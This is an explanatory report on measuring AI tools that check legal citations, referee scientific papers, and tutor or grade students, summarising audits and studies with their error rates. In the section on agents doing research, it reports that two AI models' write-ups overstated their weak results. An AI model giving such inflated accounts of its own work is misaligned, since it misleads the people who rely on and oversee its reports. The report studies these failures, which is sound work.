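A tool that misses invented cases is not worth buying. To test one, a law firm could plant 300 invented cases and reject the tool if it misses any. If the tool catches all 300, the firm can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is about 1% or less. Some of the planted cases should include a fake copy of the opinion, as in *Mata*, to test whether the tool looks for the case elsewhere or just accepts the copy.

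False holdings deserve at least as many test items because they do similar harm and a human reviewer is less likely to notice them. A tool should not get credit for detecting them based on a demonstration with short, clear claims, because models did better on such claims in PARCEL than on the misrepresented content in LePhantomCite.

Missing issues need a separate check because a tool that works through the citations in a brief can't flag an omitted case unless it does its own research. US professional rules generally require lawyers to disclose controlling authority directly against them if the other side has not, so an omission can breach a professional duty as well as weaken the brief. A firm can still buy a tool that checks only citations, as long as nobody treats a clean report as approval of the argument.

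The test briefs should be public filings, plus some drafts written by the models the firm's lawyers use. The lawyers who label them will disagree about whether some cases support some claims. The contract study found similar disagreement over which unstated assumptions a reader may add. Such items could be labelled "arguable" and shouldn't count towards the pass mark. Client files should stay out of any tool the firm has not approved. The same Justice Department office reported on a lawyer who uploaded confidential records, including two under a court's protective order, to a public AI platform.

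#### Running the tool after the lawyers

Lawyers still have to read their authorities, so the tool will usually work as a second check and find fewer new faults than it would alone. Suppose the firm files 200 briefs a year with 40 citations each, and 1% of the 8,000 citations misdescribe a real case. If the lawyers catch 64 of the 80 faults by reading, the tool, with 83% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, would catch about 13 of the remaining 16.

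The tool also raises about 800 false alarms, so only 1.6% of its flags are right. At five minutes per flag, the firm spends about 68 hours to catch 13 faults, or about five hours per fault. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the faults lawyers miss are no harder for the tool to detect than any others.

Five hours is a reasonable time to spend preventing a lost appeal but too long to spend correcting the description of a background case, so the firm could sensibly run the tool only on the citations that its argument depends on. It could also run the tool before the lawyers read anything, when more of the flags would be right. However, a lawyer who sees a report with no flags may then read less carefully. A trial with randomly assigned briefs would show which order leaves fewer faults.

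#### Who sets the threshold

A firm that sets its own threshold has a conflict of interest, because false alarms take up its staff's time while much of the harm from a miss falls on the client. The *Leiske* decision makes this worse, because the firm's policy and training protected it and the individual lawyer bore the consequences. A partner who wants fewer interruptions can raise the threshold until the tool hardly ever flags anything, and the firm will still have a policy and a checking tool to show the judge. Someone who answers for the harm to clients should therefore set the threshold, and the firm should record how much recall it gave up.

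People without lawyers are in a worse position because they bear all the consequences when the tool misses an error and may have nobody to tell them which flags are wrong. A false alarm can also hurt them if they delete a good authority because the tool could not find it in a free database. For these users, "not found, ask the court library" is a safer message than "fake". The acceptance test should measure what they do with the flags as well as whether the flags are right.

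## Use in science and mathematics

Scientific papers are easier to audit than court filings because databases index most published research. A program can look up every reference in millions of papers and count the references it cannot find.

### Two audits of invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from three services where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The check had four stages:

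1. A program searched two large indexes for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of them.
2. A small language model set aside entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. Another search left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share in papers from before ChatGPT.

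The last stage separates invented references from formatting errors. Garbled titles and obscure works led to unmatched references long before chatbots, and the unmatched share stayed fairly stable through late 2022. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise above that baseline as invented. By August 2025, the rise was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Their estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes the trend continued to the end of the year.

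This method gives a total number of fake references but can't identify them individually. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the total. Still, invented references were more common in papers and fields whose writing showed stronger signs of AI use, so language models are probably the main cause.

The total could also be too low, because the Google Scholar stage accepts a title if several papers cite it, and several papers may now cite the same invented work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. These entries may seem to confirm a fake reference, much as the fake opinions in *Mata* seemed to confirm the fake cases.

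In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of biomedical papers. *Fabricated citations* (Currier, 2026) quotes their definition, which counts a reference as fabricated if its title matches no existing publication. They used AI to set aside formatting differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

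A review of three years of biomedical papers found only 4,046 fabricated references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives the review's rate for late 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about 20 times as high.

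Much of the gap between the two audits' estimates probably comes from the references that Topaz's team excluded. The team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23% of the total, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fabricated references would have been among those left out. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024, and that finding is much more reliable than either estimate of how common fabricated references are.

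Estimates of how many papers contain hallucinated citations also depend on the definition used. GPTZero found invented citations in 1.1% of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimated that about one in twenty of them had at least two likely hallucinated references. It ignored wrong years and venues but counted real papers cited with badly wrong author lists. One of its scans cost about four cents per paper, so cost is not a good reason to skip checking.

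### Why the count says little about the argument

In Topaz's audit, 91% of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Two former medical journal editors argued in a commentary that any paper with fabricated references should face retraction, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be more proportionate when the references are incidental to the findings.

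The editors' concern about trust is reasonable, since an author who didn't check the references may not have checked anything else. But someone judging the argument also has to check whether the conclusion depends on the missing source. First Proof's referees found correct proofs with inadequate citations, and a paper whose references are all accurate can still have an unsound argument.

Better tools could improve the audits' results without fixing the reasoning. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve papers before citing them. None was invented, although some had small errors in their details. A researcher who switches from a chatbot to one of these tools could go uncounted in both audits while still citing papers for claims they don't support. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than invented references and harder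 to detect.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

Finding faults in the argument means reading the whole paper, and several companies now sell AI reviewers that do this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested some of them by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including errors in statistics, measurement and causal claims. Models found the first batch too easily, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting important information.

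GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest, 30. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, caught 57 at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents. Two economics societies have arranged to use Refine.ink's assessments in their journals' submission process.

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Pooling their results helped because they missed different errors, whereas running the same model three times found no additional ones. But the eleven systems in the results table wrote about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong. A reviewer who wanted to find all 93 errors might have to sort through hundreds of comments per paper.

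All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed the details of a study's preregistration (a plan filed before the data come in) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. A reviewer notices a missing disclosure only by knowing that it should be there, whereas a wrong number conflicts with something else on the page.

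The test has some limitations. A model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. He also doesn't know how common each kind of error is in real papers, so 71 out of 100 is not an estimate of the share of real errors that GPT-5.5 would find.

### Twelve reviewers and their false alarms

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics, and general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results. Twelve AI reviewers read both the altered papers and clean copies.

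Some reviewers got a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others got 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors that seven of the twelve reviewers caught.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citations | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 18.2% | 81.1% | 57.8% |
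| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 22.2% | 63.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It calls models from three companies, runs code to check numbers, uses computer algebra to check equations, and has to open the cited papers. Claude Code could also have fetched papers from arXiv, but its logs show that it never did. In astrophysics, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems weaker, having to open the cited papers gave Skepthical a large lead in finding citation errors, though it still missed more than half of them.

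Skepthical's overall lead is less impressive because GPT-5.5, given a shorter version of the instructions, caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, which was not significantly different from Skepthical's rate. A journal considering buying a specialised reviewer should first compare it with a well-prompted general model.

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of comments on clean copies that were clearly false. It was below 10% for most systems. This rate gives some indication of precision, but it doesn't measure how often a system flags a clean paper. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and 2.8% of them were false. Many of the others may have been right, because real papers have mistakes of their own. An editor therefore can't use such a tool to sort papers by whether it comments on them.

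Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the frontier systems, 30% of these comments were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of the comments on general issues. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to determine which mathematical comments were false, and the module could share errors with the system being evaluated. They also used models to determine which planted errors each reviewer had caught, with a human check on only one paper.

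### Google's tool and real errors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool has the best result so far on natural errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all real mistakes that had led to corrections or retractions.

The tool splits a paper into parts and uses more computing time on the harder ones. Review agents check each part with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports, using web search to catch references to nonexistent papers and theorems. The tool found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one case, the single request accepted a false claim about a class of functions, but the tool built a counterexample that invalidated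 the paper's main theorem.

The test included only 29 errors, so the tool's true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The errors were also public by then, so the model could have seen a correction in training or through web search. Every paper in the test had an error, so the test did not measure how often the tool wrongly reports an error in a sound proof.

Google offered an AI reviewing tool to people submitting papers to two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, and it reviewed over 4,700 papers. Authors' experience suggests that its feedback was wrong fairly often. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 97% said they would use the tool again, but only 55.8% considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints.

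Authors put up with this because they also learn of real problems. In the survey, 11.6% of the STOC respondents and 35.4% of the ICML respondents learned of gaps in their theory that took over an hour to fix. An author who knows the proof can dismiss a bad objection quickly and has a strong reason to want the good ones. Giving the same report to an editor would be riskier, because the editor may not be able to tell the good objections from the bad.

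### Why the detection rates differ so much

Other studies found far lower rates. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine learning papers, and two older open models caught 12.1% of them. The models also gave scores of about 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, report that their review agent found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative.

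Detection rates depend partly on the model. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Instructions can matter nearly as much. Claude Code's rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0% when it got the long version of the request, and it began writing its own programs to check the numbers. In Alharbi's test, asking the models to cross-check claims against results raised their rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

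The choice of errors also changes the result. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics but only 22% of the citation errors, so a test with more citation errors would have given it a much lower score. Litvak created a harder test by deleting sentences.

The best published score on the collection that Google used was once 21.1%, under a strict marking rule that required matching keywords. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, so some of the rise to 55.2% for a single request comes from the more lenient marking, and the rest from better models.

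Finally, a reviewer that makes more comments has more chances to catch a planted error. Litvak saw this pattern across his systems. Vendors should report their detection rate together with the number of comments per paper and the share of those comments that experts rejected.

### Judging and doing research

The planted errors in these tests mostly conflict with something a reviewer can check, but deciding whether an experiment can support its conclusion takes judgment. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with a flaw added, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The flaw might, for example, give one method more tuning than its rival or let information from the test data leak into training.

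Models had to pick the sounder of two designs twice, with their order reversed the second time. Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of individual choices but was right both times on only 43% of pairs, because its choice often depended on which design came first.

The reasons the models gave show habits that, in a reviewer, would reward a paper for sounding careful. One model preferred the flawed design because it openly disclosed a leak of information, while the sound design left the procedure unspecified. Another criticised a design for excluding certain failures, then praised the same exclusion when the order changed. Models also favoured flawed designs for following common practice.

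The score may slightly understate the models' ability. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, and human checkers judged only about 86% of the pairs to be valid.

Agents that do research themselves have similar trouble. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results, and a reader with only the write-up could not have discovered this by checking the references.

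In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from research that humans had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers then judged the agents' papers and rejected both. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs.

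Using judges who have spent months on the same question is a good way to grade research that has no answer key, but those judges have a reason to prefer their own approach. Two papers are also far too few to estimate a failure rate.

The newest models may be better at noticing when their evidence is bad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent has to measure a material's thermal properties with the help of a simulator. The agent doesn't know that the simulator may be wrong, for instance because it ignores heat escaping through the sides. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. An experiment can expose the simulator's fault, so noticing it may be easier than judging whether a question or a comparison makes sense.

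### arXiv's cap and suspensions

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, it limited submitters to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, so this doesn't show that it had no effect.

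The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. The cap also applies equally to careful and careless papers, so it usefully protects moderators' time but does not check reasoning.

Under a separate rule aimed at careless papers, arXiv can suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to nonexistent papers and leftover instructions from the model. After the suspension, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will, according to Tay.

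Such a high standard of proof suits a severe penalty, since a wrong accusation could bar an honest author from posting preprints for a year. It also limits the rule to crude faults. An author who deletes the leftover instructions and checks that each reference exists avoids the penalty, however bad the argument. Critics quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubt that arXiv's staff can enforce even this limited rule at scale.

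Existing safeguards let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which was never meant to audit reference lists. Journals did no better, since 85.3% of the unmatched references in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions.

### Explaining the work on video

STOC has gone further, with rules for 2027 that its program committee calls experiments. The committee worries about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the problem or the solution. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their papers, which would defeat the purpose of a conference.

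STOC allows each author at most five submissions and requires authors to disclose any substantial use of AI. The papers are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and its hardest parts. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must appear on screen and present. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper because its talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

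The talk tests whether the authors understand the paper, not whether the proof is sound. Authors may clearly explain a false lemma they sincerely believe, or stumble over a correct proof that a model produced. STOC is open about the fact that one of its aims is to have speakers worth listening to. The same limit applies to any use of video to check reasoning.

A talk could still expose some faults. Some First Proof solutions skimped on the hardest step, and a speaker who has to explain such a step may find that the argument is missing. But viewers can't question a recorded speaker, and an author can use a model to help write the talk. Answers to ten minutes of live questions would be harder to fake.

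The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. Watching every talk once would take 555 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, which is much less work than checking the proofs.

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has also changed its policy on AI-generated text. It banned such text in 2026, but *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors may use it for 2027 if they disclose it and take full responsibility. Disclosure helps reviewers see where to look more closely, but someone still has to check the work.

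### Before a tool screens submissions

For screening, the most important measure is the false alarm rate per paper. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of arXiv's submissions would flag about 420 papers a month by mistake, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 42. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the tool would have to review 3,000 sound papers without a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues had 30 clean copies, which were not known to be free of errors.

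A tool with a higher false-positive rate can still be useful if a flag only prompts a question to the author. Reference lookup is the best candidate, because an honest author can answer by sending the cited paper. No penalty should follow a failed lookup until the author has had a chance to reply.

In mathematics, a screening tool should be required to identify the faulty line and, where possible, give a counterexample, which a referee can often check in minutes. The tool should also be tested on correct proofs from the same field, since such tools are known to raise false objections to correct mathematics. Until a tool has passed such a test, its reports should go to authors before submission, as those from Google's tool did.

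For empirical papers, the test should include deleted information as well as wrong information. A journal could also give the tool a list of what every paper must state, such as the preregistered plan, all measures and exclusions, and how the authors calculated the main outcome. The tool would then look for the listed items instead of having to notice what is missing. Litvak did not try this, but it might have caught some of the omissions that every system missed in his test. A tool should compare designs in both orders, and a preference that changes with the order should count as no answer.

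### Before a tool certifies a result

A complete Lean proof certifies a mathematical claim if experts have confirmed that its formal statement matches the claim. A report from an AI reviewer that finds no errors is much weaker evidence. Google's tool missed three of 29 known errors, and those were errors that the papers' authors and referees had also missed. Anyone proposing to replace a referee with an AI tool should report the tool's false acceptance rate on at least 300 proofs from the same field that contain naturally occurring errors.

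No tool can certify an empirical finding from the paper alone. The text doesn't show whether the measurements took place, or how many failed experiments the authors left out. With the data and code, a tool can certify narrower claims, such as that the code produces the tables and that the analysis follows the registered plan. Each of those claims needs its own measured error rate, and the certificate should state exactly what the tool checked. Testing whether the effect is real requires new data from another laboratory.

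## Use in teaching and assessment

Students who ask for an explanation are badly placed to notice a false premise or an invalid step because, unlike most referees reading a proof, they don't yet know the subject. They may also adopt the faulty method. A lawyer who relies on a bad citation has one faulty brief, but a pupil who learns to cancel the sixes in 16/64 will get other fractions wrong until somebody works out why.

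Schools use language models to explain solutions, diagnose students' mistakes and mark answers. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so error rates need to be measured separately for each task.

### How often tutors give wrong explanations

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in autumn 2023 that gave students at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. One version, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, making logical errors in 42% of its responses and arithmetic errors in 8%.

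KQED reports that Pardos and Bhandari found errors in 25% of ChatGPT's solutions to basic algebra problems, 47% for intermediate algebra and 29% for statistics. Asking ChatGPT the same question repeatedly and keeping the most common answer cut the error rates to zero, 2% and 13%.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models solve school mathematics far more reliably. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google and the teaching platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Human tutors read every message from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and could change it before the pupil saw it. They found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. At that rate, a pupil who received 20 messages every school day would see about five factual errors a year.

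The true rate could be higher, because the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any mistake a tutor approved without noticing. LearnLM had an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, so the figure doesn't apply to a pupil who types homework into a general chatbot.

A single error rate also combines mistakes that do very different amounts of harm. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams. In one case the model invented birds and fish in a question about owning dogs and cats, which a student would probably notice. According to the study, a well-written but wrong explanation of a statistical concept is more worrying, because a student may simply learn it.

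### What students learn from a tutor that makes mistakes

The Turkish experiment also tested a second version of the chatbot, GPT Tutor. Its prompt included the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group of students had only books and notes. After practising, all the students took an exam without help. The table gives statistically adjusted scores.

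| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no significant difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful.

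GPT Base's wrong explanations don't seem to have caused the drop. Each exam problem had a similar practice problem, and Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to make logical errors on the matching practice problem. Most students had asked for the answer, and students who copy an answer without reading the steps are unlikely to pick up a faulty method. But they also miss the practice, and a more accurate chatbot wouldn't fix that. The students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

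Experiments with planted errors test more directly whether learners notice mistakes. Tiffany Li and colleagues built an introductory statistics chatbot that made specific factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by pressing a button to report problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't.

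Some of that gap may come from learners who copied a wrong answer without believing it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025) also describes its study as quasi-experimental in the abstract, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The low reporting rate is still hard to dismiss, since these learners had the means and a reason to check. Some checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which does not protect beginners.

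By contrast, a randomised experiment found that faulty feedback can help learners. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems, with feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never, or with no feedback at all. Learners who got only faulty feedback improved significantly more than those who got no feedback, as did those who got only accurate feedback. The researchers think the learners who got only faulty feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. Those learners did spend more time on the problems and reported more confusion.

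The abstract reports no such gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. Feedback that is always wrong is easier to distrust than the usually correct feedback of current tutors, so the result is weak evidence that these tutors' rare errors are harmless.

Changing how a chatbot writes can help learners catch its mistakes a little more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners detected more logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote shorter answers. When it always expressed uncertainty, they accepted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners can't use a warning that appears on every answer to decide which answers to check.

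Well-designed AI tutors can improve learning. In the UK trial, 93.0% of pupils corrected their mistake after a session with the supervised LearnLM, compared with 91.2% after a session with a human tutor and 65.4% after a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, LearnLM's pupils did 5.5 percentage points better than the human tutors' pupils, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The trial cannot show how LearnLM would perform without tutors supervising it.

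### Diagnosing a student's mistake

A teacher who knows why a pupil went wrong can choose what to explain next. An AI model that diagnoses pupils' mistakes can overlook an error or mark correct work as wrong. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up, calls these "missed errors" and "false errors". For example, a chatbot misses an error when it praises a pupil for writing 7 × 8 = 54, and it reports a false error when it rejects a valid proof because the proof differs from the sample solution.

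Errors in reasoning are more likely to be missed when the answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) used nearly 21,000 real answers from Eedi, each with the pupil's explanation. One question was (−8) − (−5). A pupil might ignore the signs, subtract the smaller number from the larger to get 3, and then add a minus sign because both numbers are negative. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

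Only 1.6% of the answers were correct but had flawed reasoning. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, detected 84% of a sample of 61 such answers, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 72% to 91%. It also wrongly flagged 6% of the correct answers with sound reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela calculate about 4.3 false alarms for every real detection, but they appear to have applied the 6% rate to wrong answers as well. If the model screened only correct answers, there would be about 2.6 false alarms per detection. A teacher could handle that many by asking each flagged pupil a second question, but should not put the flags straight into a report.

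An easier remedy is to change the questions. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases, because in both a common mistake gives the right answer. Question writers can work through the known mistakes beforehand and choose numbers so that each mistake leads to a wrong answer.

A tutor who notices that something is wrong still has to name the misconception. Imran and Bulathwela cite work by Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, also on Eedi data, in which models' accuracy fell sharply as the number of possible misconceptions grew. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor states how many misconceptions the model had to choose from.

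Several models can also agree on a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared models' and humans' diagnoses of pupils' difficulties in tutoring conversations. In one conversation, a pupil correctly stated two steps of a division before the transcript became unclear. The human reference gave no diagnosis because the pupil's final answer was unknown, but the models agreed on a "conceptual gap". When pupils had some other difficulty, this was also the models' most common misdiagnosis. A school that relied on agreement among three models could end up reteaching a concept the pupil understands.

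A tutor also has to keep track of what the student believes, even when the belief is false. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested this on 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. If someone states a belief and asks whether they hold it, the correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

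The question is odd, and correcting the false belief instead of confirming that the person holds it may be an attempt to help. The newer models in the test also did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person (95%) than when it belonged to the speaker (62.6%), so instructions that describe the pupil in the third person might avoid much of the problem. None of these models is current. But a tutor that replaces a false belief with the right answer, without identifying what the pupil thinks, has not diagnosed the pupil's misunderstanding.

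### Agreement with human markers

Researchers usually compare automated marks with human ones by quadratic weighted kappa, the measure used for the olympiad proofs. It can be written as

κ = 1 − D/E

Here, D is the average squared difference between the two markers' marks for the same answer. E is the average squared difference when the marks are paired at random.

By convention, a kappa above 0.70 is good enough for automated scoring. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) credits the field's agreement standards to Williamson and colleagues (2012). *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) calls values above 0.70 substantial and values above 0.80 strong.

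Human examiners don't always reach 0.70 themselves. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) had two examiners mark each of 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the UK exams taken at 16. They then gave models the question, the mark scheme and the answer.

| Subject | Kappa between the two examiners | Average kappa between the best model and each examiner |
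|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Science | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A model can agree with examiners more than they agree with each other because both examiners make random errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that agreement between examiners can therefore underestimate what a perfect marker would achieve. If each examiner's mark is the true mark plus an independent error, and the examiners agree with each other at a kappa of r, a marker who always gave the true mark would agree with them at a kappa of about 2r/(1 + r). For English that is 0.79, so the best model's 0.75 is higher than a typical examiner's kappa but lower than a perfect marker's.

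These results are impressive, but they have limitations. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which wrote the mock exams, and they chose the best model for each subject using the same answers on which they report results. The English result is based on only eight questions.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, also found models that matched human graders, but some failed when their instructions changed. On a computer vision exam marked out of 35, two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average, while the best model differed from the average of the two by 1.64. The researchers then added three sentences telling the models to be harsh and never to give partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly. Of 17 open models, 14 became unusable, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. The leading closed models became harsher but kept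 grading. A teacher could easily add similar instructions without suspecting that they invalidate the vendor's test results.

### How a high kappa can hide unfair marks

Suppose a human marks 100 students' answers to a four-mark question, and 20 students get each mark from 0 to 4. Three of the 20 with full marks used a correct method that isn't in the mark scheme. A model gives those three students zero and agrees with the human on the other 97.

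The squared difference is 16 for each of the three students, so D = 3 × 16/100 = 0.48. Pairing the marks at random gives E = 4, so

κ = 1 − 0.48/4 = 0.88

That is well above 0.70, and higher than the two examiners achieved in GCSE maths. Yet the model failed every student who used the unusual method. It could give seven such students a mark of zero and still score 0.72.

A marker that is off by one mark for 48 students with middling marks, too high for 24 and too low for the other 24, has almost the same kappa, about 0.89. An exam with many questions will average out most of those small errors, but not the first model's errors if the same inventive student loses marks on question after question.

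Models sometimes mark students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's, though it is unclear how often. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, with teaching assistants on 30 students' proofs. The model sometimes did this, and it also penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. On the last part of the problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 93% of the solutions, but the model agreed with each group on only 33%.

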